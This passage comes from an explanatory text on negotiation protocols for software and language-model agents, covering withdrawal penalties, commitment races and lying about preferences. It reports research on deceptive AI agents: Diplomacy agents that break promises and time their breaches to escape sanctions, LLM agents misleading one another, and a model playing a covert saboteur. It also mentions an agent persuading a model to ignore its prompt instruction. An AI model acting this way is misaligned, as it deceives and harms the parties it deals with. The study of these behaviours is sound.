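Suppose the carrier can earn 80 elsewhere. If it withdraws, it gets 60. If it stays, there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will withdraw, which would give the carrier 110, and a 77.5 per cent chance that it will get the contract price of 52.5. That averages 65.4, so the carrier stays.

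This can leave both parties worse off. If the buyer's alternative price is 25, the buyer stays too, because 25 plus the penalty of 30 exceeds 52.5. The buyer then pays the carrier 52.5. Had the carrier withdrawn, it would have earned 60, and the buyer would have paid 25 and received 20, for a net cost of 5.

The buyer does not have this problem, because it decides last and already knows whether the carrier has withdrawn. If both must decide at the same time, both are more reluctant to withdraw. Sandholm and Lesser give an example with the same price and penalties of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the carrier, in which both pay if both withdraw. Without strategic reasoning, the buyer would withdraw if its alternative was below 26.25, and the carrier would withdraw if its alternative was above 82.5. In equilibrium, the thresholds are 20.5 and 90.2. Even so, both parties do better than with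 no contract.

Sandholm and Lesser favour decisions in sequence, partly because the last party's choice is simple and partly because the equilibrium is always unique. In practice, though, each party wants to wait for the other, since a party that hears of a withdrawal can keep quiet and collect the penalty. If nobody can enforce the order, Sandholm and Lesser recommend that each party send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. As with the sealed bids, neither party can then adapt its answer, but the decisions are simultaneous again.

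### Setting the penalty

The simplest guide to the size of a withdrawal penalty is the loss that the withdrawal causes. Suppose the warehouse companies have signed Q, can pay each other in units of utility, and still have their old storage, worth 45 to each. If C withdraws, A loses 15 and B loses 20. A penalty of 35, with 15 going to A and 20 to B, leaves both as well off as under Q. C gets 50 from Q, so it would withdraw only for a building worth more than 85 to it, and then nobody would be worse off than under Q.

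Once A and B have given notice, their fallback may be worth only 30. If C then withdrew, they would lose 30 and 35, so the penalty would have to rise to 65. A contract can allow for this by raising the penalty on set dates. Sandholm and Lesser recommend rising penalties for another reason. If the penalty stays low, agents may keep leaving contracts and signing similar ones without end.

A mistaken forecast can make a bad contract look good. In one of their examples, a seller can get 55 without a contract but loses that option by signing. The contract pays 60, and the buyer can withdraw by paying 10. The seller believes the buyer's alternative price will be between 50 and 150, in which case the buyer would never withdraw. The price actually lies between 0 and 100, so the buyer withdraws half the time, and the seller gets 35 on average instead of the expected 60. Companies that give something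 up when they sign should therefore base the withdrawal penalty on their own loss, not on a guess about how likely the other side is to withdraw.

Early systems usually fixed the penalty in advance, as an amount or a percentage of the price. An and Lesser, in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, instead let the agents include it in their offers. They simulated markets with 2 to 20 buyers and as many sellers, who met in random pairs and could leave one contract for another. Short-sighted agents took any immediate gain, while others estimated what later offers might bring. The table shows the total cost of the work divided by the lowest possible cost, so lower numbers are better.

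| How the penalty is set | Short-sighted agents | Forward-looking agents | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the offers | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| No penalty | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |

Having no penalty was the worst choice in every column and led to four times as many withdrawals as a penalty of 10. A high fixed penalty was also worse than a moderate one because it left agents stuck with their first contract.

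Including the penalty in the offers gave the best results, but there was little bargaining over it, because the buyer proposed a price and a penalty and the seller could only accept or refuse. Short-sighted buyers used a formula that attached a high penalty to a low price, since a buyer with a cheap contract does not want to lose it. Forward-looking buyers arrived at the same pattern by searching for the best offer. Much of the advantage may therefore come from matching the penalty to the price, which a designer could do without negotiation.

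Some systems set the penalty only after the withdrawal. In the US government's auctions of radio frequencies, bidders could retract their bids, and the government then resold the licence. If the new price was lower, the bidder who had retracted paid the difference. This protected the government, but bidders could not know in advance what retracting would cost. Fixed penalties avoid that uncertainty. Mitsubishi used them when it applied Sandholm and Lesser's method to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

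### What agents earn by breaking deals

Penalties and courts work only if someone can enforce them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, examined what happens when nobody can. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then move at the same time. Players gain by coordinating, because one player's army can support another's, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

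The study predates the current language models, and its agents exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. They used one of two protocols, and each contract covered two players and only the next turn:

- Under *Mutual Proposal*, the only possible contract is peace. Two players have a peace contract if each proposes it to the other, and neither may then attack the other's provinces or help someone else to do so.
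- Under *Propose-Choose*, each player can propose to every other a contract that fixes all the moves of both. Each player then chooses one contract from those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same one, so a proposal that mainly benefits its author usually fails.

To find good contracts, the agents simulated the next turn under many possible deals and looked for those with a high Nash product.

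The researchers first made the contracts binding. They mixed one to six negotiating agents with silent ones that otherwise played the same way, and ran 10,000 games for each mixture. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 56 per cent more often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators. Diplomacy is a contest, so the negotiators' extra wins meant fewer wins for the silent players, whereas two companies that sign a contract may create value without taking it from a third.

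Some agents were then able to break contracts. A *Simple Deviator* agreed to deals and ignored them when it moved. A *Conditional Deviator* assumed that its partner would keep the deal and searched for the best move in response. Both did better than the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. *Binary Negotiators* stopped making deals with any agent that had broken one. *Sanctioning Agents* went further and tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game. They chose moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's, so they would accept a lower chance of winning if it reduced the offender's by more. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, the deviators won much less often than those agents.

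An agent that knows about the sanctions can time its breaches. A *Learned Deviator*, tuned to play against six Sanctioning Agents, kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was large and the other players had little power left to retaliate. Under Mutual Proposal, it broke its first contract at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It honoured 99.8 per cent of its contracts and won 1.7 per cent more often than the Sanctioning Agents. Under Propose-Choose, it honoured 99.7 per cent and won 1.0 per cent more often.

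Sanctions therefore made constant cheating unprofitable and nearly removed the gain from any cheating. The 99.8 per cent figure also shows that a good record can guarantee little, because this agent won more than half of the few games in which it broke its word. A company that judges a partner by the share of past deals it has kept should also check whether breaking any of those deals would have brought a large gain.

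Agents that punish deal-breakers also set themselves back. Kramár and colleagues found that agents may stop punishing when many others break deals, so a population of Sanctioning Agents is only nearly stable. Punishment also works only if the agents will deal with each other again and can see the breach. In Diplomacy, every player sees every move, but the warehouse companies may sign only one lease together, and A might not notice that B had sublet half of its space. They would need inspections, much like the inventory checks in GenCoord, to detect a breach, and a penalty or a court to punish it if they won't deal with each other again.

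Kramár and colleagues suggested that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. In 2026, Sarker and colleagues set up repeated games with language models instead of game-playing programs. The same agents go through a sequence of negotiations, and the trust they form in one can influence how they vote in the next. The first proposal with enough votes becomes the agreement and ends the game, so agents can mislead each other during the talks but, unlike Diplomacy players, cannot break a deal.

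## Committing in advance to get a better deal

Signatures and withdrawal penalties bind a party to a deal it has already made. A party can also bind itself before talks begin, by making it impossible or very expensive to accept less than a stated amount. This is called *pre-commitment*, and it is meant to make the other side choose between conceding and getting nothing.

### Gaining by giving up options

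The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by limiting its own choices. When A and B shared the landlord's rebate of 100, A could ignore B's threat to refuse anything below 80. Suppose B signs a contract before the talks to pay a charity 50 if it ever accepts less than 80. Accepting 75 would now leave B with 25, so A has to believe the threat. A can get either 20 or nothing, so it should offer B 80. Without the contract, B would have got 47.4.

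The contract helps B only if A learns of it in time and B cannot cancel it. If A doesn't know about it, A offers 47.4, B has to refuse, and both lose.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, describe two of Schelling's methods for committing to a bargaining position. A government can announce its position in public, so that backing down would be very damaging, or it can send a delegate whose narrow mandate everyone can see. Their recent example is the Turkish president's public statements in 2022 about Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which expert observers saw as an attempt to win concessions.

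Such commitments can fail. Suppose a government insists on a certain climate target because of its emissions per head, then learns from new data that its emissions are higher than it thought. It now has an excuse to give way, which Miettinen and Vanberg, borrowing from Schelling, call a *loophole*.

### When both sides try it

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford examined what happens when both sides can try to commit and neither can be sure of succeeding. In a simplified version of his game, A and B have one chance to share 100. Each can announce that it will take no less than 90, or stay silent. An announcement binds the party that makes it with probability 0.4, and otherwise that party is free to accept less. If neither party is bound, they split the sum equally. If one is bound, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both are bound, there is no deal.

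| | B announces 90 | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces 90** | 42 and 42 | 66 and 34 |
| **A stays silent** | 34 and 66 | 50 and 50 |

A gets more on average by announcing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore announce, and each gets 42 on average instead of 50. The talks fail 16 per cent of the time even though, unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no values are private.

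When announcements are more reliable, staying silent can become the better response to one. If each announcement binds with probability 0.9, a party facing an announcement of 90 gets 9.5 on average by also announcing 90, and 14 by staying silent. A party that is the only one to announce gets 86 on average, so each side wants to announce first.

According to Miettinen and Vanberg, Crawford showed that when commitments are likely enough to fail, both sides make aggressive commitments that clash in the only equilibrium. They add that in a later model by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, a small cost of committing can make deadlock considerably more likely.

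### Passing for a stubborn negotiator

A party that cannot bind itself may still profit if others suspect that it never gives way. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published the best-known model of this in 2000. Suppose A and B each demand 60 out of 100, and the sum loses 10 per cent of its value every day. Whoever gives way gets 40. Each might be a truly stubborn type that will never do so. B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is stubborn, while A puts the chance for B at only 1 per cent. The reasoning then runs as follows:

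1. Waiting a day is worthwhile only if the other side gives way the next day with a probability of at least 22 per cent, since 0.9 × (0.22 × 60 + 0.78 × 40) is about 40.
2. In equilibrium each side gives way at about that rate, which leaves the other just willing to wait. Every day without a concession makes it more likely that the silent party is truly stubborn.
3. At this rate, B would be certain that A is stubborn after about nine days, while A would need about 18 days to be certain about B.
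4. The two must reach certainty at the same time. Otherwise an ordinary A would have to give up by day nine, just before an ordinary B gave up, and it would do better to hold on.
5. B therefore has to close the gap at the start, by giving way immediately 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 possible Bs, 90 give way and ten remain. One of those ten is truly stubborn, so A now also suspects B with a probability of 10 per cent.

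An ordinary A gets 58 on average and an ordinary B gets 40. Neither is likely to be stubborn, but A gains a great deal because B has more reason to suspect A of being stubborn than A has to suspect B. A company could get the same advantage if its suppliers knew that some of its agents never concede.

With more parties, each has to track how stubborn it thinks every other party is, and the models soon become too complicated to solve. Miettinen and Vanberg cite one exception, Zizhen Ma's model of three parties under majority rule. The model has an efficient equilibrium, and a party's payoff does not always rise with its chance of being stubborn.

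### Three parties that each announce a minimum

Miettinen and Vanberg's own model leaves out doubts about character and keeps the announcements. It adds a commitment stage to the Baron–Ferejohn game, so that each round has five steps:

1. All parties simultaneously announce the least they will accept.
2. Each announcement binds with probability ρ, independently of the others. Everyone sees which ones bind.
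3. A lottery picks the proposer, whose own announcement then lapses.
4. The proposer suggests a division. A party whose announcement binds has to reject anything below its minimum.
5. If enough parties accept, they have a deal. Otherwise the sum shrinks, and the next round starts with new announcements.

Suppose three parties divide 100, the sum loses 10 per cent a round, and ρ is 0.8. Under unanimity, there is an equilibrium in which everyone announces 49.1. What happens next depends on the two parties that respond to the proposal:

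| Responders whose announcements bind | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | No deal, because paying both would leave the proposer only 1.9 |
| One | 32% | That responder gets 49.1, and the other two get 25.5 each |
| Neither | 4% | The proposer gets 49.1, and the others get 25.5 each |

A deal passes in only 36 per cent of rounds, so the parties can expect to share 84.9 in total, or 28.3 each. A one-round delay reduces the value of each share to 25.5, so a party without a binding announcement accepts that amount.

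No party can gain by changing its announcement alone. If A asked for more than 49.1, the proposer would rather wait than agree, even when the other responder was free to settle. If A asked for a little less, say 45, there would still be no deal when both announcements bind. To get a deal in that case, A would have to lower its demand to 100 − 49.1 − 25.5 = 25.5, which it could have had without announcing anything. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium with delay exists under unanimity for any number of parties and any value of ρ between 0 and 1.

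Sometimes there is also an equilibrium without delay. Suppose each party announces 35. Even if both responders' announcements bind, the proposer keeps 30, which is what it could expect from waiting, so a deal always passes in the first round. If A announces 40 instead and the other responder has a loophole, A gets 40 and gains 5. If the other responder's announcement binds, the deal fails in that round and A can expect only 30, a loss of 5. The higher announcement is therefore better for A whenever loopholes are more likely than not, so this equilibrium exists only if ρ, the probability that an announcement binds, is at least 0.5.

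| ρ | Chance of a deal per round, aggressive equilibrium | Announcement | Total value shared | Does a prompt equilibrium also exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 41.1 | 98.1 | No |
| 0.6 | 64% | 43.2 | 94.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 36% | 49.1 | 84.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 19% | 57.9 | 70.1 | Yes |

Weak commitments make some delay unavoidable but cheap. Strong commitments make it possible to avoid delay altogether, but much more costly to fail.

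The threshold depends on the exact rules. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) let the proposer's own announcement bind as well, which raises the threshold for three parties from 0.5 to about 0.63. The other main results stay the same. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, the later version that makes this change, has since been published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.

### Why leaving one party out removes the delay

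Now suppose two votes out of three are enough. Without announcements, a responder accepts 30, as in the Baron–Ferejohn game. If A makes a binding announcement that it will accept no less than 40, the proposer gives the other responder 30 and A nothing.

Matching high announcements don't last either. Suppose all three agents announce 40, and B is the proposer. If the announcements of A and C both bind, B needs only one of them and might choose at random, so A gets 40 half the time. If A announced 39 instead, it would get 39 every time this happened and lose nothing in other cases. C would then do better to announce 38, and so on. The competition ends at 30, the amount each would accept without any announcement.

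Miettinen and Vanberg prove the same for groups of any size under every rule short of unanimity. Even if nine out of ten parties must agree, the proposer can leave out the one demanding the most. No party wants to be left out, so they all lower the demands they announce, and the first proposal passes.

Under unanimity, by contrast, larger groups do worse. The prompt equilibrium requires ρ to be at least 0.5 with three parties, 0.79 with five and 0.92 with ten, because in a larger group someone is more likely to have a loophole that another party can exploit. Letting the parties announce one after another instead of all at once doesn't solve the problem, since with three parties it only lowers the threshold to about 0.47.

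### How far the result carries

The model assumes that a party left out of a deal is no worse off than with no deal. This fails in the warehouse, where B and C could pass R and leave A 10 points worse off. Miettinen and Vanberg present this as a trade-off between slow decisions and decisions that harm someone who voted against them. They suggest that an all-but-one rule might be a good compromise, because it stops a single party from blocking a deal and is less likely to harm people than a simple majority. With three parties, however, all-but-one and a simple majority are the same rule.

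Announcements in the model last for one round, which is unrealistic for an agent with fixed instructions. Miettinen and Vanberg also consider very short rounds, in which an announcement almost never fails before the vote. The equilibrium with prompt agreement then always exists, but so do equilibria with long delays. In the most aggressive one, several announcements must fail in the same round, which practically never happens, so the talks are worth almost nothing to each party. Whether a group gets a quick deal or none depends on what its members expect of one another.

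The model also assumes that every party can see which announcements are binding, and that strategies are stationary. If the parties could punish earlier behaviour, many other outcomes would be possible, as with Shaked's strategies.

The failed proposals under unanimity in the Bilbao experiment by Miller and colleagues fit the prediction, but they do not test its cause because the players had no way to commit. Some players rejected offers that were clearly better for them than continuing to bargain. The researchers conclude that no subgame-perfect equilibrium can explain this, even with strategies that depend on the past. They also mention an experiment by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman in which letting players talk to each other removed the costly delays under unanimity. Communication may help people reach the equilibrium with prompt agreement, but whether it would do the same for software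 agents is an open question.

### When the negotiator is software

A program can be written so that it cannot give way, whereas a human delegate can always find an excuse to. Suppose C's principal writes a program that signs only S, publishes the code and gives up the right to change it before the deadline. A and B can then accept surpluses of 5 and 3 or get nothing, so they should sign S, and C gets 85 instead of 50. If A's principal has also published a program that signs only Q, there is no deal, and all three companies keep their old storage. If two votes could bind all three, C's program would be useless, because A and B could pass Q without C's signature.

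Publishing an agent's code does not prove much unless the others also have evidence that the agent runs this code and that its principal cannot step in. A company that can still contact its agent could change the instructions, although it could close this loophole by depositing money with a third party and forfeiting the deposit if the instructions change. An instruction in a language model's prompt is an even weaker commitment, because another agent might persuade the model to ignore it.

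The voting rule affects what instructions a principal will want to write. Miller and colleagues describe a model by Bård Harstad in which voters choose a representative to bargain for their district. They tend to pick someone hard to please if a deal needs a large majority, and someone keen on a deal if it needs a small one. A designer who chooses unanimity should therefore expect the companies to send tougher agents.

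Programs can also make conditional commitments, such as "sign Q if the other two programs would sign it too". This helps when everyone wants the same outcome and only fears that the others will back out. It doesn't help A and C, who want different contracts. DiGiovanni (2023) stresses in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that methods for reaching an outcome all parties prefer do not necessarily determine which of several good outcomes to choose.

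### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit gets the better deal, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The Commitment Races problem* that this rush could end in disaster for advanced AI systems. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment it learns of before making its own. It therefore gains by committing before it learns about the others, even though it would make a better decision with more information.

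In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. One considers it unfair to ask for more than the Nash solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Neither means any harm, but they end up in conflict when they meet. The same could happen with the warehouse, where the Nash solution favours Q and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours S. If A's agent uses the Nash solution and C's agent uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each refuses the contract that the other considers fair, and nobody gets a new warehouse.

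Kokotajlo answers two common objections. The first is that capable agents would not make such foolish commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early makes them commit before they have thought enough. The second is that costly threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program can commit more easily and credibly than a person, because it only takes a change in its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less. Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious, and supports the argument with reasoning, not experiments.

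Attempts to dismiss the worry have not settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that an agent can resist pressure by committing itself before it simulates the other side. Its author soon added a note about a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposal keeps a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. DiGiovanni expects that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this too confident. Each side may think the risk of conflict worth taking even if an actual conflict would be bad for everyone.

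A protocol can reduce the damage by delaying when published commitments take effect, to give parties whose minimums clash time to withdraw theirs. The parties might then compete to be the last to withdraw, so the protocol also needs rules for withdrawing.

The parties can also agree on a milder result in case their commitments clash. For example, the warehouse companies could hold a lottery with equal chances of Q and S, which would give them average surpluses of 10, 11.5 and 22.5 instead of zero. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change like this that leaves everyone better off whatever strategies they were using. But C loses less from a clash if the lottery follows it, so C may insist on S more readily. C would have to promise not to, and the others would have to believe it. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether AI models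 behave or reason in ways that would rule out such improvements.

### Accepting an unfair demand only some of the time

A party that always accepts fixed demands will face unfair ones, while a party that refuses every demand it considers unfair loses every deal with a partner whose idea of fairness differs even slightly. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on decision theory, describes an alternative suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to accept unfair demands at random, just rarely enough that making them brings no advantage.

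Suppose an equal split of 100 is fair and the other side demands 60. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the demand brings 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, the same as a fair proposal. With a probability slightly below 5/6, it brings less. The table uses a rule that takes one more point from the other side's average for every 10 points of excess demand:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Average for the side making the demand | Average for the responder |
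|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 82% | 49 | 32.7 |
| 70 | 69% | 48 | 20.6 |
| 80 | 59% | 47 | 11.8 |
| 90 | 51% | 46 | 5.1 |

The rule also works against commitments the other side made earlier. If B has its contract with the charity and will take no less than 80, A can agree to 80 with a probability just below 5/8. B then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it has gained nothing from its commitment. A doesn't need to know when B committed, or whether B is bluffing.

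People already do something similar, but more harshly. *Ultimatum Game* quotes one set of results in which responders accepted 96 per cent of equal splits of $10, 79 per cent of offers of $4, 45 per cent of offers of $3 and 20 per cent of offers of $1. A proposer who kept $5 therefore earned $4.80 on average, one who kept $6 earned $4.74, and one who kept $9 earned $1.80.

Language models are less predictable. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, had them play the same game with different stakes and opponents. According to BFI's research brief on the study, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), some models accept minimal amounts, some reject low offers as people do, and some give away well over half. A designer should therefore have a program apply the acceptance rule and draw the random number.

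Models that accept almost anything also weaken the defence for everyone else. Suppose a seller cannot tell which kind of agent it faces. Demanding 60 brings it 49 on average from an agent that uses the rule and 60 from one that always accepts. If more than one agent in eleven always accepts, the demand becomes profitable again, and the other agents would have to refuse more often to make it unprofitable.

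### What the defence costs

The defence leaves the responder worse off every time someone tests it. Against a demand of 60, the responder gets 32.7 on average instead of the 40 it could have had by accepting, and 18 per cent of the talks fail. The loss is worthwhile only if the defence discourages such demands, so the other side must know the rule before it makes its demand.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee in financial risk management who told their boss in advance how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating, from 100 per cent for the best to 50 per cent for the worst. The rating was average, which meant a 90 per cent chance of staying, and the employee stayed after the roll of a ten-sided die. The employee had offered to draw the number in a way the boss could check. A negotiating agent would need such a method, because otherwise it could refuse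 on purpose and blame chance.

Comments on the post point out that someone who has already fixed a demand without looking at anyone's acceptance rule cannot respond to that rule. Refusing then hurts the responder without changing the demand. DiGiovanni similarly objects to relying on fair commitments because the other side has its own reasons to make its demand independent of what the responder will do, and the two sides may still clash. The rule makes unfair demands unprofitable on average, but it cannot stop an agent from making them.

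### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The acceptance rule depends on a standard of fairness but does not supply one. If A believes that a 60 to 40 split is fair and B believes that an equal split is, B's rule makes one deal in six fail, although neither side is trying to exploit the other. *Ultimatum Game* mentions a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no method of choosing deals can always be efficient and also give parties no reason to lie about their utilities, so a method that never rewards false claims must sometimes waste possible gains.

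Rejecting unfair offers can greatly reduce an agent's surplus when there are few possible deals. Suppose A considers Q fair and C insists on S. C's surplus is 5 under Q and 40 under S, so A should accept S with a probability just below 5/40, or one in eight. The talks then fail about seven times out of eight, and A's average surplus falls from 5 to about 0.6. If C considers S fair and the others propose Q, C has to accept Q rarely enough that neither of them gains by proposing it. B's surplus is 3 under S and 20 under Q, so C can accept Q at most 15 per cent of the time. The companies would lose much less if they could adjust the rent or pay each other.

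When the parties can adjust the terms, they can give up some value instead of risking the whole deal. In the earlier post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky recommends accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In the post's example, the fair deal gives each side 12, no cooperation gives each 8, and the other side claims that 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair. Under this rule, you would refuse that deal but could accept 10 for you and 11 for the other side. Both sides then get less than 12, so the other side has not gained from its claim.

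A comment on the post suggests giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. In the dispute over 60 to 40, A would get 50, B would get 40, and the remaining 10 would go to neither, for instance to a charity. Both do better than under random refusal, which gives them 49 and 32.7. Another comment notes that A's share no longer depends on what A thinks B deserves, so A could name a lower figure for B without losing anything. Taking a little from A for each point by which it lowers B's share removes that incentive.

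With three parties, the responders also have to coordinate their refusals. Suppose a fair split of 100 gives each party a third, but C demands 40 and leaves 30 each for A and B. C's demand becomes unprofitable if the deal passes with a probability just below 5/6. If A and B each independently accept with that probability, the deal passes only 69 per cent of the time, and all three lose more than necessary. A and B can avoid this by sharing one random draw or by each accepting about 91 per cent of the time. *Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's idea to any number of parties, each with its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

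## Lying, obstruction and hidden alliances

Any rule for a fair division needs figures for what each party stands to gain, and the parties supply most of those figures themselves. A party that supplies false figures can get more than its fair share even if the rule is fair. A party can also stall talks it wants to fail, make a secret pact with one of the others, or send messages that take control of another party's agent.

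### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

In their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied agents that swap tasks to save effort and may lie about the tasks they have. An agent can hide a task, invent one that it could not produce if challenged (a *phantom*), or invent one that it could (a *decoy*).

Suppose two couriers work from the same depot, and each has one parcel for North and one for South. The round trip is 30 km to North and 10 km to South, on separate roads, so each courier would drive 40 km alone. They agree to split the addresses in the way that maximises the product of the kilometres each saves. Whoever goes North saves 10 and whoever goes South saves 30, so the product is 300 either way. They toss a coin to decide who goes where, and each expects to drive 20 km.

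Courier 1 can do better by hiding its South parcel. It then seems to have only 30 km of driving to save. If it went North, it would apparently save nothing, so the product would be zero. If it goes South, it apparently saves 20 km and courier 2 saves 10 km, for a product of 200. The rule therefore sends courier 1 South, where it also delivers the hidden parcel, and it drives only 10 km.

Courier 1 can also gain by inventing a parcel, called a phantom. It claims to have one for a village beyond South, which would make the south round trip 35 km. If courier 1 takes the south road, the apparent savings are 30 for courier 1 and 10 for courier 2. If courier 2 takes it, they are 35 and 5, which gives a lower product. Courier 1 therefore gets the south road again, and drives only 10 km because the village parcel doesn't exist. Nobody finds out, since courier 1 was supposed to deliver it.

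One remedy is a lottery that picks one courier to make the whole round, with the odds set so that both couriers expect the same saving. The table shows the average distance courier 1 actually drives.

| What courier 1 says | Addresses split | Lottery for the whole round |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 20 km | 20 km |
| Hides the South parcel | 10 km | 21.25 km |
| Invents the village parcel | 10 km | 27.7 km |

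If courier 1 hides a parcel, it has to make a special trip to deliver it whenever the lottery assigns the whole round to courier 2. If courier 1 invents a parcel instead, it seems to have more work to save, so the lottery assigns it the round more often, 69 per cent of the time. In the other 31 per cent of cases, courier 2 asks for the parcel and discovers that it does not exist. A decoy, such as an empty box, prevents this, but courier 1 still has to drive just as far.

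Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that a courier gains nothing from decoys under such lotteries if an extra address never adds more to a long round than to a short one. This holds when the roads branch out from the depot without meeting again. Where roads form loops, a decoy can benefit the liar because the invented address can lie on the liar's own route but off the combined one. The lottery is also weaker against hiding when the liar has much more work than the other courier, because the liar then expects to drive most of the round anyway and can deliver the hidden parcel along the way.

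### Overstating a walk-away value

Companies choosing premises have no parcels to inspect. Suppose the three warehouse companies report their utilities and walk-away values to a mediator, which picks the acceptable contract with the highest product of surpluses. If all three are honest, the mediator picks Q, whose product is 1,500. The next highest is 600.

C now claims that its present storage is worth 49 to it instead of 45. Its apparent surplus falls to 1 under Q and 36 under S. The product of the three surpluses is 15 × 20 × 1 = 300 for Q and 5 × 3 × 36 = 540 for S, so the mediator picks S and C gains 35 points. Any claim above about 48.2 leads the mediator to pick S. A can retaliate by claiming that its own storage is worth 51, which rules out S.

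| | A reports 45 | A claims 51 |
|---|---|---|
| **C reports 45** | Q | Q |
| **C claims 49** | S | Q |
| **C claims 52** | S | No deal |

C does best with the smaller lie, which wins S if A is honest and still gets Q if A lies. With the larger lie, C risks the same clash as with announced minimum demands, but it can quietly drop a false report later, which a party can't do with a demand it has committed to.

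Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a complete solution in the two-party case, but the mediator can make lying unprofitable if the companies can pay in units of utility. The method, often called a Clarke tax after the economist Edward Clarke, charges each party for the loss its report causes the others. The mediator chooses the option with the larger sum of reported utilities, which is S, with 183 against 175 for Q. Without C's report it would have chosen Q, which gives A and B 125 together instead of 98. C therefore pays the difference, 27, and keeps 58.

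C's payment depends only on what A and B report, so C cannot lower it by lying. If the money went to A and B, they would exaggerate their losses to collect more, so it has to leave the group, for example to a charity. This leaves the companies collectively worse off than if everyone had been honest without the payments.

The tax also fails when two agents lie together. If A alone adds 30 to its reported utility for Q, the mediator switches to Q, but A pays a tax of 18 for a gain of 10. If B also adds 30, the mediator would still choose Q if it ignored either agent's report, so neither pays any tax, and C loses 35 points.

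*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives a language model the neutral role. The model talks briefly with each side, infers that side's preferences and applies them to the deal. Parties may speak more freely to a neutral model than to a rival. But if the model's conclusions determine the contract, C has as much reason to mislead it as to mislead the mediator that uses the formula.

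### A saboteur among five parties

A party that wants no deal can prevent one without misstating any numbers. It rejects reasonable offers, proposes contracts it expects to fail, and justifies both with a plausible concern. A single refusal is weak evidence of obstruction, because a tough but honest party would refuse many of the same offers. A pattern may emerge when the same parties meet repeatedly, and Sarker and colleagues tested whether language models could spot it and act on it.

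Their games build on a 2024 framework by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which language models negotiated in cooperative, greedy and adversarial roles. Each negotiation was separate, and one party opened the talks and chose the final deal. Sarker and colleagues instead put every proposal to a vote and had the same five parties play 20 games in a row, each about a new project. In the main setting, a company called SkyDrop and a city transport department bargained hard, a privacy group and a couriers' guild were more eager to settle, and an aviation safety body secretly wanted every game to fail.

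A deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds, and 8 to 10 of the 1,024 possible deals suited all four honest parties. A second setting had new private scores, only one hard bargainer, and 7 or 8 such deals. The researchers ran each series of 20 games ten times under each condition.

After every game, each agent read the public record and gave every other party a trust score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. The agents carried nothing else over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

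- In the *beta reputation system*, the model only counts good and bad behaviour, such as keeping to a compromise or dropping a promised endorsement without explanation. A formula turns the counts into a score. With three good observations and one bad one, the score is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67. Older evidence gradually loses weight.
- With a *rubric*, the model rates each party on five measures, including how often its "no" was one of exactly two that sank a deal, how often others accepted its proposals, and whether its votes matched its stated priorities. The new score is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the latest rating, so a party at 0.5 that is rated 0.2 drops to 0.41.
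- In *free-form* scoring, the model chooses its own criteria and combines old and new ratings in the same way.

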